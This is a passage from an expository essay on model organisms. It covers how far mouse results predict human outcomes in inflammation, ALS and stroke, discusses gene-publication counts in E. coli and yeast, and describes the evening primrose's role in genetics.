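Curators can improve the odds a little by favouring strains with a striking defect caused by a single gene, as the obese and scurfy mice had, but many ordinary strains have one too. In 1989 a mouse with sparse hair and short ears appeared at the Jackson Laboratory, and its keeper gave the strain to a colleague's collection when he retired. *Disheveled Hair and Ear (Dhe), a Spontaneous Mouse Lmna Mutation* reported in 2010 that the cause was a mutation in *Lmna*, a gene biologists already knew was involved in several human diseases.

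## Where mouse results failed to predict human results

Coleman was right about leptin in mice, but the hormone does little for most people with obesity. Mouse research can succeed as biology and still disappoint as medicine. A biologist who wants to explain how mice control their appetite only needs a result that is true of mice. A doctor needs a result with external validity, the degree to which a result in one system holds in the system one cares about. (The same problem arises when researchers move from one AI model to another.)

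A gene often has a similar role in mice and humans, as *Foxp3* does, but a drug can fail in more ways. It has to reach the right tissue at a safe dose and in time to help, and the process it blocks has to matter as much in patients as it did in mice.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data

A serious injury or infection can cause inflammation throughout the body, which can itself be fatal. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) reports that nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs meant to block this response in critically ill patients had all failed.

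To find out whether mice were a poor guide, Seok and colleagues compared gene activity in white blood cells from humans and mice. The human samples came from 167 people with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers given a low dose of endotoxin. Endotoxin is another name for lipopolysaccharide, the bacterial molecule that Beutler's mice could not sense. For each of the three conditions, the researchers also had samples from 16 treated and 16 untreated mice.

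The researchers chose genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in people, and they had mouse data for the counterparts of 4,918 of these genes. They compared the changes using R², which is 1 when two sets of changes fit a straight line perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Between injured and burned patients, R² was 0.91, and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was never above 0.09, and only 47% to 63% of the genes changed in the same direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

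Takao and Miyakawa, in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015), reanalysed the same data but kept only genes whose expression had changed significantly in both species. Of these, 77% to 93% changed in the same direction, and correlations between mice and people ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

The two sets of correlations are on different scales, which exaggerates the contrast. Seok and colleagues squared theirs, so their 0.09 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.3. But most of the disagreement comes from the choice of genes. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 200 of them also change, 170 in the same direction as in patients. The other 800 hardly respond in mice, so their measured changes are mostly noise, and about half of them (400) match the human direction by chance. The share of genes that changed in the same direction is then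 57% among all 1,000, which is not much better than chance, but 85% among the 200 that responded in mice.

Takao and Miyakawa called the earlier analysis's failure to find similarities "purely a result of the inappropriately biased methodologies", as quoted in *Pick one* (2014), a blog post about the dispute. Their concern about noise was reasonable, but Seok and colleagues had partly anticipated it. When Seok's team instead chose genes by how mice responded, R² for the mice still reached only 0.22. It also stayed below 0.3 for the 105 genes that changed most in people.

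The opposite criticism is that Takao and Miyakawa left out the genes on which mice had failed. Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, agree that this overestimates the similarity. When they applied the same rule for selecting genes to more of the data, 121 of 137 comparisons were significant, so the rule could not distinguish good mouse models from bad ones. However, the rule would not produce agreement by itself, because if the two species responded independently, only about half of the genes that changed in both would change in the same direction.

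Both results therefore seem correct, but they apply to different sets of genes. A gene that responds in both species usually responds in the same direction. But these mouse experiments are a poor guide to what a gene does if a researcher knows only that it responds in patients, as would be the case when choosing a drug target from patient data.

Weidner and colleagues also ran an analysis that used all the measured genes instead of a selection. They sorted the genes into groups that work together in inflammation and compared which groups became more or less active in each condition. The results matched significantly in 96% of comparisons between two human conditions, 57% of those between a human and a mouse condition, and only 47% of those between two mouse conditions. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* resembled most patients fairly well, as did mice with a surgically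 punctured gut, for which Seok and colleagues had found almost no correlation with burned patients. Mice given endotoxin by mouth did not resemble most patients well.

This is a good reason to ask which mouse experiment resembles which disease, rather than whether mice in general resemble people. But Weidner and colleagues picked the best mouse models after seeing the data, so the ranking needs testing on new data. None of the three analyses tested whether drug results from mice with more human-like gene activity better predict which drugs will work in people.

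The strain may matter too. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* questions the comparison of varied patients with nearly identical mice from one inbred strain. If the researchers had used Beutler's C3H/HeJ strain, for example, the mice would hardly have responded to endotoxin.

### ALS drugs that did not work in mice either

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the neurons that control muscles and usually kills within a few years. The standard mouse for testing ALS drugs carries about 23 copies of a mutant human *SOD1* gene that causes one inherited form of the disease. By 2008, at least 50 papers had described treatments that made these mice live longer, but only one drug, riluzole, had also helped patients. Sean Scott and colleagues at the ALS Therapy Development Institute investigated why in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard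 murine model*.

ALS TDI analysed records from 5,429 of its own mice to find out what could distort a result, then retested eight treatments from the earlier papers under better controls. Its paper *Power and Control* reports that none of them significantly extended the animals' lives.

The earlier researchers had often overlooked differences between the mice. Males and females develop the disease at somewhat different rates, and the mutation's effect can change between generations, as Popular Science's *Why basic biology is so important in biomedical research* explains. A mouse can also lose copies of the mutant gene. If several of these mice end up in the treated group, a useless drug can seem to work. ALS TDI's *What's Your Number* recommends excluding any mouse with fewer than 16 copies.

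Small groups make such accidents more likely. Suppose untreated mice live for 130 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. If a laboratory gives a useless drug to ten mice and compares them with ten others, the treated group will live at least nine days longer on average about once in 45 tries. With 40 mice in each group, this would happen about once in 35,000 tries. If laboratories mostly publish striking results, readers will see the lucky result without the other 44.

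*Make mouse studies work* (Perrin, 2014) reports that the institute had tested more than 100 potential drugs in these mice, and that other groups had found many of those drugs to slow the disease. Over the previous decade, about a dozen treatments that had helped animals went on to human trials. All but one failed, and that one prolonged survival only marginally.

The eight retested treatments did not work in mice, so they are not evidence that mice differ from people. Better mouse experiments could have spared patients some pointless trials.

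But careless experiments may not explain all the failures. *Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* argues that chance and selective publication probably could not account for all the modest benefits that several drugs had shown in these mice. The mouse may be a good model of ALS caused by *SOD1* mutations but a poor model of the other forms, which most patients have. The history of tofersen, a drug that reduces production of the SOD1 protein, fits this explanation. It worked in rodents with the mutant gene, and US regulators approved it in 2023 for patients with *SOD1* mutations. However, they relied on a drop in a marker of nerve damage because the main trial had not shown a clear slowing of symptoms.

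### Stroke drugs and elderly patients

In the most common kind of stroke, a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. Researchers have tried for decades to find drugs that keep the affected neurons alive. One candidate, NXY-059, did well in animals but failed in people.

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 5% of treatments tested in animals win approval. It also describes a comparison of 37 stroke treatments across 209 animal studies, 75 early human trials and 50 large final-stage trials. The measured benefit shrank at each stage. Many of the animal studies did not assign animals to treatment at random or did not blind researchers to which animals had received the drug. The animal studies and early trials were often too small, and the studies measured different outcomes.

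The animals also differed from the patients. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while many stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. The timing of treatment can matter just as much. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, and people after about 19.4 minutes. A drug might work equally well in animals and people at 9.5 minutes but fail in patients who receive it ten minutes later.

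### How 86% agreement can coexist with 5% approval

Ineichen and colleagues gathered 122 reviews comparing animal and human research on 367 treatments for 54 diseases. To allow time for development, they calculated the main rates from 281 treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier.

| Diseases | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
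| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Half of the treatments never reached a human study, so the 5% does not mean that 95% failed in people. The figure also depends heavily on which diseases the reviews covered. More than half of the treatments were for the heart and circulation, and hardly any of those won approval. Among the others, about 10% did.

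*The 5% Problem*, a 2026 survey of papers that cite this figure, describes it as the approval rate for treatments that succeed in animals. This is slightly inaccurate because Ineichen and colleagues did not require success in animals. The survey found that some authors defend animal research in particular fields, others think the figure proves that animal research is scientifically exhausted, and many cite the figure but still use animals.

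Ineichen and colleagues also found a much more encouraging result in the reviews. For 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, 79% of the animal studies were positive, as were 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials. They compared the share of positive clinical studies with the share of positive animal studies for each treatment, then pooled the ratios to get 0.86, which they call 86% concordance.

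The 86% figure is a pooled ratio, so it cannot show how often animal studies correctly predicted the human result. Suppose drug A works in half of its animal studies and all of its human ones, while drug B works in all of its animal studies and half of its human ones. The ratios of human to animal success are 2 and 0.5, and pooling them with equal weight gives 1, because such analyses average ratios by multiplying. The concordance would be 100%, yet anyone who chose between the drugs using the animal studies would have picked the one that worked less often in humans.

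Even if the 86% figure were accurate, it would be compatible with few approvals. Ineichen and colleagues counted a human study as positive if it reported a benefit on any outcome, and many early trials are small and have no control group. Regulators want better evidence of benefit, as well as evidence that the drug is safe. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that animal studies and early trials often agree because the same weaknesses inflate the results of both. They think this is more likely than that overly strict approval rules hold back many good treatments. The share of positive results falls from 62% in all clinical studies to 50% in randomised trials, which fits their view.

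For 49 of the treatments, the first animal experiment was published after the first human trial, so it could not have guided the decision to begin testing in people.

Older estimates of success also depend on whether they include interventions that weren't tested in clinical trials. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, describes an analysis of 101 articles that had promised new treatments or ways to prevent disease based on animal data. Researchers had tested 16 of the promised interventions in clinical trials, and 12 had a positive result. The success rate was 75% among those tested and 12% among all those promised.

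*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of success, counting a drug only if it was the first of its kind to win approval for the use tested in animals. The paper reviews 1,257 studies of sudden injuries in small animals, 70% of them in rats and 23% in mice. Of the 83 drugs with enough human data to classify, only three (3.6%) met that definition. But only 15 had clearly failed in trials. Regulators had approved 29 for other uses, and 27 were still experimental or lacked enough evidence for approval.

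### Which failures more mouse research can repair

Mouse researchers can fix weak experiments by using larger groups, assigning animals at random, and not telling the person who measures the result which animals received the drug. Entwistle and colleagues reviewed studies published between 1990 and 2010. Only 18% clearly used a sound method of randomisation and only 34% clearly blinded the person assessing the outcome, though some of the others may have taken these steps without reporting them. Better experiments often show only that a drug does not work, which saves money and spares patients an ineffective drug but does not give them a treatment.

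A poor match between the induced disease and the human one is harder to fix. Researchers can give stroke drugs to old mice with high blood pressure, or delay treatment to the point when patients would realistically receive it. For ALS, the methylene blue paper suggests retesting promising drugs in mice with a different mutant gene, *TDP43*, which may better reflect most human cases. But researchers first have to study patients to learn what to reproduce in mice. If nobody knows what causes most cases of a disease, a laboratory can study a mouse version of it for decades without learning whether it matches the human disease.

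More mouse research cannot remove a difference between mice and humans. Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and people, but the animal studies did not reveal a severe side effect because it is caused by a virus that rodents do not carry. Using more mice or better blinding would not have revealed the side effect. Researchers can sometimes reduce a species difference by giving mice human genes or cells, but they need human evidence to know which differences matter.

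These causes are often difficult to tell apart. Seok and colleagues found that changes in gene activity faded within hours to four days in mice but lasted one to six months or more in patients. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to species, because the mice had burns on 25% of their skin, compared with a median of 53% in the patients, who also had surgery, transfusions and many drugs. Mice with much larger burns would have needed intensive care to survive, which was not available for mice. Seok and colleagues also note that doses of endotoxin that kill mice are hundreds of thousands of times larger than a dose reported to cause shock in a person. This strongly suggests a species difference, even though shock and death are different outcomes.

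No one has measured what share of failures each cause explains. ALS and stroke research had both weak experiments and mouse diseases that poorly matched the human ones, so the evidence does not justify blaming most failures on mouse biology. It also gives no reason to expect that better experiments alone would make most of the drugs work.

### Treatments that did come from mice

Checkpoint immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack cancer, grew out of mouse research. Some molecules on the surface of T cells restrain them. In 1995 researchers found that mice without one such molecule, CTLA-4, died within weeks as their T cells invaded their organs. The following year James Allison's group reported that blocking CTLA-4 with an antibody caused mice to reject tumours. US regulators approved ipilimumab, an antibody that blocks CTLA-4, for advanced melanoma in 2011. Tasuku Honjo's group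 used mice lacking the gene for PD-1 to show that this molecule also restrains T cells, and drugs that block it now treat many cancers. Allison and Honjo shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

The mice even gave some warning of the main side effect, which is that these drugs often cause the immune system to attack a patient's own gut, skin or glands. They were less useful for predicting how many people would benefit. Ipilimumab alone shrinks tumours in only a minority of melanoma patients. Ineichen and colleagues describe a similar gap for a cancer-killing virus. Tumours regressed in 80% to 100% of cases in animal experiments but in 0% to 24% in human studies.

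Rodent research on inflammation has also had successes. *Novel translational model of resolving inflammation triggered by UV‐killed E. coli* credits rodent models with much of the current range of anti-inflammatory drugs, including those that block TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation. TNF blockers failed in critically ill patients but are now a standard treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers therefore have to judge how well mouse results predict human results disease by disease, because a single figure for all mouse research would hide both the successes and the failures.

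### US policy on animal tests

The US government has begun to reduce its reliance on animal tests. Congress changed the law in 2022 so that the evidence a company needs before it tries a drug in people can come from other methods. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to reduce animal testing in drug development, and the National Institutes of Health announced that it would put more emphasis on research methods based on human biology. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that a group of experts saw results from the plan after a year, but still expected difficulty in using the new methods on a large scale and in getting other countries to adopt compatible rules.

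On 21 September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The rule clarifies that companies may use human cells, computer models or organs-on-chips (small devices that hold living human cells) where appropriate. It does not ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence. The agency also published 25 examples of how companies had used such methods. The FDA Modernization Act 3.0 was still before Congress around the start of October, according to Species Unite's *FDA Proposes Long-Awaited Drug Testing Update*.

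In *Progress! Animal Testing Reduced Thanks to Federal Rule Changes*, Vázquez (2026) counts more than 20 federal actions to reduce animal testing, including the closure of the National Institutes of Health's last in-house beagle laboratory. The changes could spare hundreds of monkeys and other primates a year, and more than a million horseshoe crabs. Manufacturers use the crabs' blood to check drugs for endotoxin.

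The FDA's rule concerns whether a drug is safe enough to try in people, whereas the ALS and stroke drugs mostly failed because they did not help patients. Human cells on a chip avoid the difference between species, but they can still be a poor match for an elderly patient with several illnesses. Researchers can also run chip experiments with too few samples and no blinding.

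## What publication counts show about discovery rates

Even if every mouse result held in humans, research on the mouse could still yield less for the effort than it once did. The strongest numerical evidence of such a decline in any model organism comes from counts of papers about each gene in *E. coli* and yeast. These counts show that biologists are identifying gene functions slowly and unevenly. The most striking fall is in the number of yeast genes written about for the first time, but much of it happened because few genes remained that no one had written about.

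### Counting papers by gene

Most papers about genes discuss several, so counting every paper in full for every gene in it would exaggerate how much work each gene has received. Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues (2023), in *About the dark corners in the gene function space of Escherichia coli*, divided the credit instead. If gene A appears 30 times in a paper, gene B 15 times and gene C 5 times, A gets 0.6 of the paper, B gets 0.3 and C gets 0.1. The score of gene *i* is the sum of its shares over all papers *j*:

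*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*n*ᵢⱼ / *n*ⱼ)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times gene *i* appears in paper *j*, and *n*ⱼ is the total number of times all genes appear in that paper. A score of 1 is one full publication equivalent (FPE), which equals the coverage from one paper entirely about that gene.

The group's software found 171,590 papers that named at least one of the 4,273 protein-coding genes in the standard laboratory strain. The 342 genes with 100 FPEs or more, 8% of the total, accounted for 65% of the literature. More than half of the genes had fewer than 10 FPEs each and together accounted for less than 4% of the literature.

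The number of genes mentioned at least once rose quickly from 1965 to 2009, then more slowly, and levelled off around 2019 at about 95% of the list. Meanwhile, the number of papers published each year grew faster, rising by about 66 a year from 1970 to 2007 and by about 776 a year from 2007 to 2021.

Tantoso and colleagues found that 235 of yeast's 6,691 genes accounted for about 45% of the literature. The number of genes mentioned for the first time peaked at about 300 a year in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 30. The fall began just after the complete genome appeared in 1996, which the researchers consider tragic because the sequence was supposed to speed up discovery. But the sequence was published one chromosome at a time from 1992, and first mentions rose steeply during that period, so some of its boost to discovery may have come before 1996.

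First mentions of genes show how much of a fixed list has been covered, if a mention is accepted as a sign of knowledge. The number of papers per newly mentioned gene is closer to a measure of discoveries per unit of effort, but it counts only a gene's first appearance as a discovery.

### How much of the fall was unavoidable

A gene can be mentioned for the first time only once. By 2019 about 200 *E. coli* genes had still never been mentioned, so even very productive biologists could not have kept introducing hundreds of genes a year. The annual yield in the saturation model falls for the same reason.

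A better measure is therefore the chance that an unmentioned gene gets its first mention in a given year. Suppose yeast's first mentions fell in a straight line from 300 to 30 a year over 25 years. About 4,100 genes would have had their first mention. Another 640 still have none, so about 4,700 genes were unmentioned at the start. The chance for each was then about 6% a year (300 out of 4,700), and it is now about 5% (30 out of 640). The real decline was uneven, so the first figure is rough. But the chance for each remaining gene clearly fell much less than the annual total, which fell tenfold.

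The number of yeast papers kept growing. If biologists had spread the extra work evenly, the chance for each remaining gene should have gone up.

Genes with a little literature provide a better test because many more of them are left. The table shows how many genes had not yet reached each level of coverage when the researchers counted, and whether the number reaching it each year was rising or falling.

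| Coverage | *E. coli* genes still below it | *E. coli* genes reaching it each year | Yeast genes still below it | Yeast genes reaching it each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mention | 176 (4%) | Falling since 2009 | 640 (10%) | Falling since 1997 |
| 1 FPE | 868 (20%) | Falling since 2009 | 2,087 (31%) | Falling since 2000 |
| 5 FPEs | 1,835 (43%) | Perhaps falling since 2013 | 3,801 (57%) | Perhaps falling since 2013 |
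| 10 FPEs | 2,366 (55%) | Rising | 4,760 (71%) | Rising |

The best evidence of a real slowdown is that fewer yeast genes reach 1 FPE each year than in 2000, although nearly a third of the genes have yet to do so. The evidence at 5 FPEs is weak. Chance alone would produce trends as strong as those observed about 9% of the time for *E. coli* and 7% for yeast. The researchers also seem to have chosen the starting years after looking at the curves. A trend line that starts at a peak will usually slope downwards, so even the stronger results are somewhat less certain than they look.

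The dates in the yeast column suggest another explanation. A large group of genes may have entered the literature together in the 1990s and been accumulating FPEs ever since. First mentions peaked in 1997. The number of genes reaching 1 FPE peaked around 2000 and the number reaching 5 FPEs around 2013, while the number reaching 10 FPEs was still increasing in 2021. Genes that reach 10 FPEs take about 20 years on average to do so after their first mention.

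Tantoso and colleagues interpret the growth at 10 FPEs and above as a move towards safer work on well-studied genes. The growth at 100 FPEs fits that interpretation, but growth at 10 FPEs also means that more poorly studied genes are becoming better known, because a gene that reaches 10 FPEs this year had fewer last year.

### The projected finishing dates

Both papers end by projecting how long the remaining genes will take to reach 10 FPEs, the level at which they treat a gene as finished. The projection is about 25 to 30 years for *E. coli* and about 50 for yeast. About 80 *E. coli* genes reach 10 FPEs each year, and 2,190 genes with some literature have not reached it, which gives 27 years. In yeast, the figures are about 100 a year and 4,800 genes, which gives 48 years.

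The projection that all yeast genes will reach 10 FPEs in 50 years contradicts another one in the same paper. Only about 70 genes a year reach 5 FPEs, so Tantoso and colleagues estimate that it will take about 55 years for all of them to do so. The genes cannot all reach 10 FPEs before they have all reached 5, so 50 years is too short on the paper's own assumptions. About 960 genes are now between the two levels. If 100 genes a year reach 10 FPEs and 70 a year reach 5, this group will be empty in about 32 years, and after that no more than 70 a year can reach 10.

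The yeast list may also never be finished in this sense, because some of its 6,691 entries are probably not genes.

A gene's score is also a poor guide to whether anyone knows what the gene does. Of the 932 yeast genes with unknown functions, at most 640 have no literature, so at least 292 have appeared in papers. Conversely, the software found no papers on an *E. coli* gene called *paaE*, although biologists had already identified the enzyme it encodes. When the researchers searched by hand for papers on the 176 genes for which the software had found none, they found at least one for 31 of them.

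The *E. coli* paper also estimates that discovering a gene's function from scratch costs about $5 million, based on 20 papers at $250,000 each. But those papers were partly about other genes, so they amount to between 5 and 10 FPEs for the gene in question. If the cost is divided in the same way as the credit, the estimate falls to between $1.25 million and $2.5 million.

### What a paper is worth

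Some of the recent surge in *E. coli* papers probably comes from the search method. The software searched the full text of open-access papers but only the abstracts of the rest. Open-access publishing expanded greatly after the mid-2000s, so the software could find genes mentioned in the body of many recent papers that it would have missed in older ones. This change cannot explain the fall in first mentions, because searching more text should find more of them.

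Many of the papers name a gene without really being about it. The *E. coli* gene with the highest score encodes β-galactosidase, an enzyme that biologists everywhere use as a laboratory tool. But the method does not count genes that appear only in the supplementary tables of large experiments, so a screen could reveal something about hundreds of little-known genes without changing their scores.

The method also cannot distinguish a routine paper from a major discovery about a familiar gene. For example, it counts the discovery that MinD moves back and forth in *E. coli* only as a small addition to the existing literature on that gene.

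*Model organism databases* (Oliver, Lock and colleagues, 2016) shows that papers on fission yeast have come to report many more results. Biologists publish about 500 of these papers a year, and the number has been fairly steady. Curators at the species' main database read them and record each result as an "annotation", which links a gene to, for example, a function or a defect. A typical paper from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s produced five to ten annotations. The average was over 20 by 2005 and 35 by 2016, even without counting large-scale experiments. The average paper had also come to cover almost ten genes.

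The number of results recorded per paper rose severalfold while the number of papers hardly changed. This means more discoveries per unit of effort only if papers take no more work than they used to, and they probably take much more. Testing one idea in several ways can also produce several annotations. Oliver and colleagues were also arguing for continued funding of such databases, including the one that supplied the figures. Still, their figures are a good reason not to infer from a flat number of papers that researchers in a field have stopped learning more each year.

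### Papers by species

Research on the fruit fly has levelled off in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,962 publications on the fly from 1984 to 2024. Output grew by an average of 13% a year until the late 1990s, doubling about every six years, and then stabilised. Research on the nervous system, ageing, daily rhythms and immunity continued to grow, making up a larger share of the total.

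If all papers were equally valuable, these totals would measure discoveries per year, but not discoveries per unit of effort, because they leave out how many people did the work.

*Publication trends in model organism research* (Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen, 2014) followed the official model organisms of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) over 40 years and found that official status did not guarantee a growing number of papers. In the journal *Genetics*, papers on other species have declined sharply since 1960, but the variety of species studied has not. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* cites their work and reports that about half of papers were on model organisms in the 1960s and 1970s, and about three-quarters from 1990.

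Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, found a stronger shift in research on the nervous system and behaviour. In 1997 US laboratories published 53 papers on fruit flies and 28 on all other insects. In 2017 they published 106 on fruit flies and 16 on other insects, so the fruit fly share rose from 65% to 87%. Over the same period the number of US National Science Foundation grants for such research fell from 200 to 70, and the decline was in grants for work on species without advanced genetic tools.

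The papers shifted before the grants did, so Farris concludes that researchers or the journals that reviewed their work, rather than funders, started the change. New methods for altering genes worked in only a few animals, and researchers switched to those animals. Outside the United States, the number of papers on other insects did not fall significantly.

Popular species can still lose their position. *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law* surveyed developmental biology journals in which mice and flies accounted for two-fifths of the papers. The fly and the zebrafish overtook animals that had been more popular, possibly because large genetic screens had opened up new questions, while interest in the chick and the rat rose and then declined. If researchers simply chose species in proportion to past papers, the ranking would have stayed the same.

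These comparisons show where researchers put their effort, but do not measure any of the three kinds of return. Concentrating on a few species can help. Fly laboratories, for instance, could combine one another's GAL4 and UAS lines. But it can also mean that nobody studies the species in which a discovery would be easiest, and biologists needed microbes other than *E. coli* to explain CRISPR.

### The dispute over fly funding

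A field can also make fewer discoveries because it has less money. In 2015, Wangler, Yamamoto and Bellen warned in *Fruit flies in biomedical research* that a funding crunch was discouraging fly researchers. Texas Children's *Fruit fly research paves the way for biomedical discoveries* reported that funding through R01 grants, the NIH's main grants for individual laboratories, had dropped by 17% across all fields in six years. It added that inflation had taken away another 18% and that fly research had lost more than other fields.

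The NIH disagreed, and its director, Francis Collins, presented a new analysis of flies, worms, zebrafish and frogs since 2008 at a genetics conference in July 2016. Its main finding was that R01 proposals using model organisms succeeded more often than R01 proposals in general (Genes to Genomes, *Policy Points*). According to the conference's *Meeting Report* (2016), the NIH had found no reduction in fly funding and criticised the earlier study for relying on simple keyword searches.

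The criticism of keyword searches is reasonable, because a proposal about mice may mention flies in passing and a fly proposal may not use the expected word. NIGMS, one of the NIH's institutes, had at least two people read every application that its keyword search found. Farris checked samples of 100 papers from a search for mouse research. Searching by topic had wrongly included 13 to 17 papers per sample, and searching by title would have missed 36 to 39.

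The success rate is a weaker reply because it leaves out researchers who are too discouraged to apply, the group Wangler, Yamamoto and Bellen were worried about. Suppose 100 fly researchers apply and 20 get grants, and a few years later 60 apply and 15 get them. The success rate has risen from 20% to 25%, but the number of grants has fallen by a quarter.

Some fly researchers were more concerned about the NIH's priorities. ASCB's *Researcher Who Made the Fly Fly Again in Genetics Criticizes NIH Narrowing* describes an article in which Allan Spradling, who helped turn P elements into a genetic tool, accused the agency of favouring mammals. In August 2025 FlyBase, the main fly database, announced that its NIH grant had been terminated. The Transmitter later reported that FlyBase had raised enough money for another year but did not know whether the grant would return.

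### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, in several industries. They divided the growth rate of some useful quantity by the number of researchers working to increase it, adjusted for pay. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of their study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had declined in farming and medicine, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years in the US economy as a whole.

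Bloom and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of diminishing returns in research, but their result depends partly on measuring progress as a percentage. Suppose a field has 1,000 findings and 100 researchers add 100 a year, which is growth of 10%. Once the field has 10,000 findings, the same yearly output from 100 researchers is growth of only 1%. Productivity has fallen by 90% on their measure, although each researcher finds as much as before. Percentages make sense for chips, because engineers want each generation to be better by a similar factor. They make less obvious sense for biology, where constant productivity would require each researcher to discover ten times as much a year once the field knows ten times as much.

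Bloom and colleagues looked at single products because productivity across a whole economy could fall just from researchers spreading out over more products, even if returns on each product held steady. They found that returns fell within single products too. But a measure confined to one product or question cannot show how productive the next one will be, and fly researchers moved on to new questions once the search for embryo-patterning genes had slowed.

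### Why researchers return to familiar genes

A slowdown could mean that the remaining genes are hard to study or that few people try. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Thomas Stoeger, Martin Gerlach, Richard Morimoto and Luís Nunes Amaral examined how biologists choose which human genes to study. They could predict fairly accurately how many papers a gene had from a few of its chemical, physical and biological properties, along with what biologists knew about related genes in model organisms. Some of these properties, such as how active a gene is, affected how easy it was to study with older methods. The study doesn't measure any of the three kinds of return, but its results help explain why some genes get more attention than others and suggest that biologists still favour genes that were convenient to study decades ago.

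Careers and grants give biologists reasons to stay with well-studied genes. Tantoso and colleagues found that even among *E. coli* genes first mentioned in 1995 or later, those that reached 10 FPEs took about 15 years on average. A young biologist's grant usually lasts five years or less, and reviewers want preliminary results, which nobody has for an unstudied gene.

Better technology seems to have helped least in the first stage of research on a gene. Yeast genes that reached 1 FPE took an average of 6.8 years from their first mention, both among all genes since 1965 and among those first mentioned since 2000. Later stages appear to have become much faster, but part of the difference arises because the slowest recent genes are missing from the average. For example, a gene first mentioned in 2000 that needs 30 years to reach 10 FPEs would not have reached them by 2022. The first-stage average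 also leaves out the slowest recent genes, so that stage may have become slower.

A funder could find out how much of the slowdown comes from these incentives by awarding 15-year grants, at random among qualified applicants, to study genes with almost no literature. If the grant holders worked out the genes' functions much faster than biologists do now, the problem would have been that too few people were willing to try. Otherwise, the genes themselves would be the more likely obstacle.

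## Why some organisms lasted and others fell out of use

The fruit fly, *E. coli*, yeast and the mouse are famous because research on them succeeded. Listing what they have in common cannot show why they lasted, because organisms that biologists gave up may have had the same features. This problem is called survivorship bias. The evening primrose, the fungus gnat, the bread mould and the viruses that infect bacteria were all once prominent in genetics but later became less so.

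### The evening primrose

In 1886 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries noticed unusual evening primroses (*Oenothera*) in an abandoned potato field. When he grew their seeds, a few of the offspring differed sharply from their parents, and some of the new forms bred true. He concluded that species go through "mutating periods", when new species appear in a single step.

This theory about a plant was mistaken, but Morgan took a version of it seriously. Genes to Genomes' *Happy 150th to a fruit fly wrangler who changed the world* describes the historian Robert Kohler's argument that Morgan chose the fly because he wanted to start a mutating period in a wild species. Fly genetics therefore began partly as a test of the theory. Morgan had a student use ripe bananas to catch wild flies, probably because he thought inbred laboratory flies had already begun their mutating period.

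The plant's chromosomes had misled de Vries. Normally, each chromosome from one parent pairs with its match from the other, and the pairs separate independently when sex cells form. A plant with seven pairs can make 2⁷ = 128 combinations. In many evening primroses, however, the chromosomes have swapped ends, so each one matches parts of two others and they link in a ring. If all 14 are in the ring, they separate as two fixed sets of seven, and the plant makes only two kinds of sex cell. According to Oxford University Herbaria, Otto Renner observed in the 1920s that these plants pass on traits in unchanging blocks, and Ralph Cleland traced this to the chromosomes.

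If the two sets are called α and β, a plant that fertilises itself should have offspring that are one-quarter αα, one-half αβ and one-quarter ββ. But *Growing evening primroses (Oenothera)* explains that lethal factors can eliminate the αα and ββ offspring, so all the survivors are αβ, like their parent. The plant is a hybrid that looks like a pure-bred species. When this arrangement occasionally fails, differences that the plant has carried unseen for generations can appear all at once, and de Vries took the resulting plants for new species.

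Hugo de Vries's mutation theory, which he based on the evening primrose, was losing support by 1915. The fruit fly was a good choice for finding general rules of heredity, but the evening primrose was a poor one because its genes hardly ever separate, which makes them hard to map.

But the evening primrose turned out to suit a narrower question, how chloroplast genes help to keep species apart. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, have their own DNA. In most crops and laboratory plants, they come from the mother along with the mitochondria, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. *Graph-based models of the Oenothera mitochondrial genome capture the enormous complexity* notes that evening primroses inherit chloroplasts from both parents but mitochondria from only one. Because their chromosomes are also inherited in whole sets, researchers can give one species the chloroplasts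 of another in two generations and leave its other genes unchanged. (Snell needed at least 14 generations to move one gene between mouse strains.) *A photosynthesis operon in the chloroplast genome drives speciation in evening primroses* used this method.

### The fungus gnat

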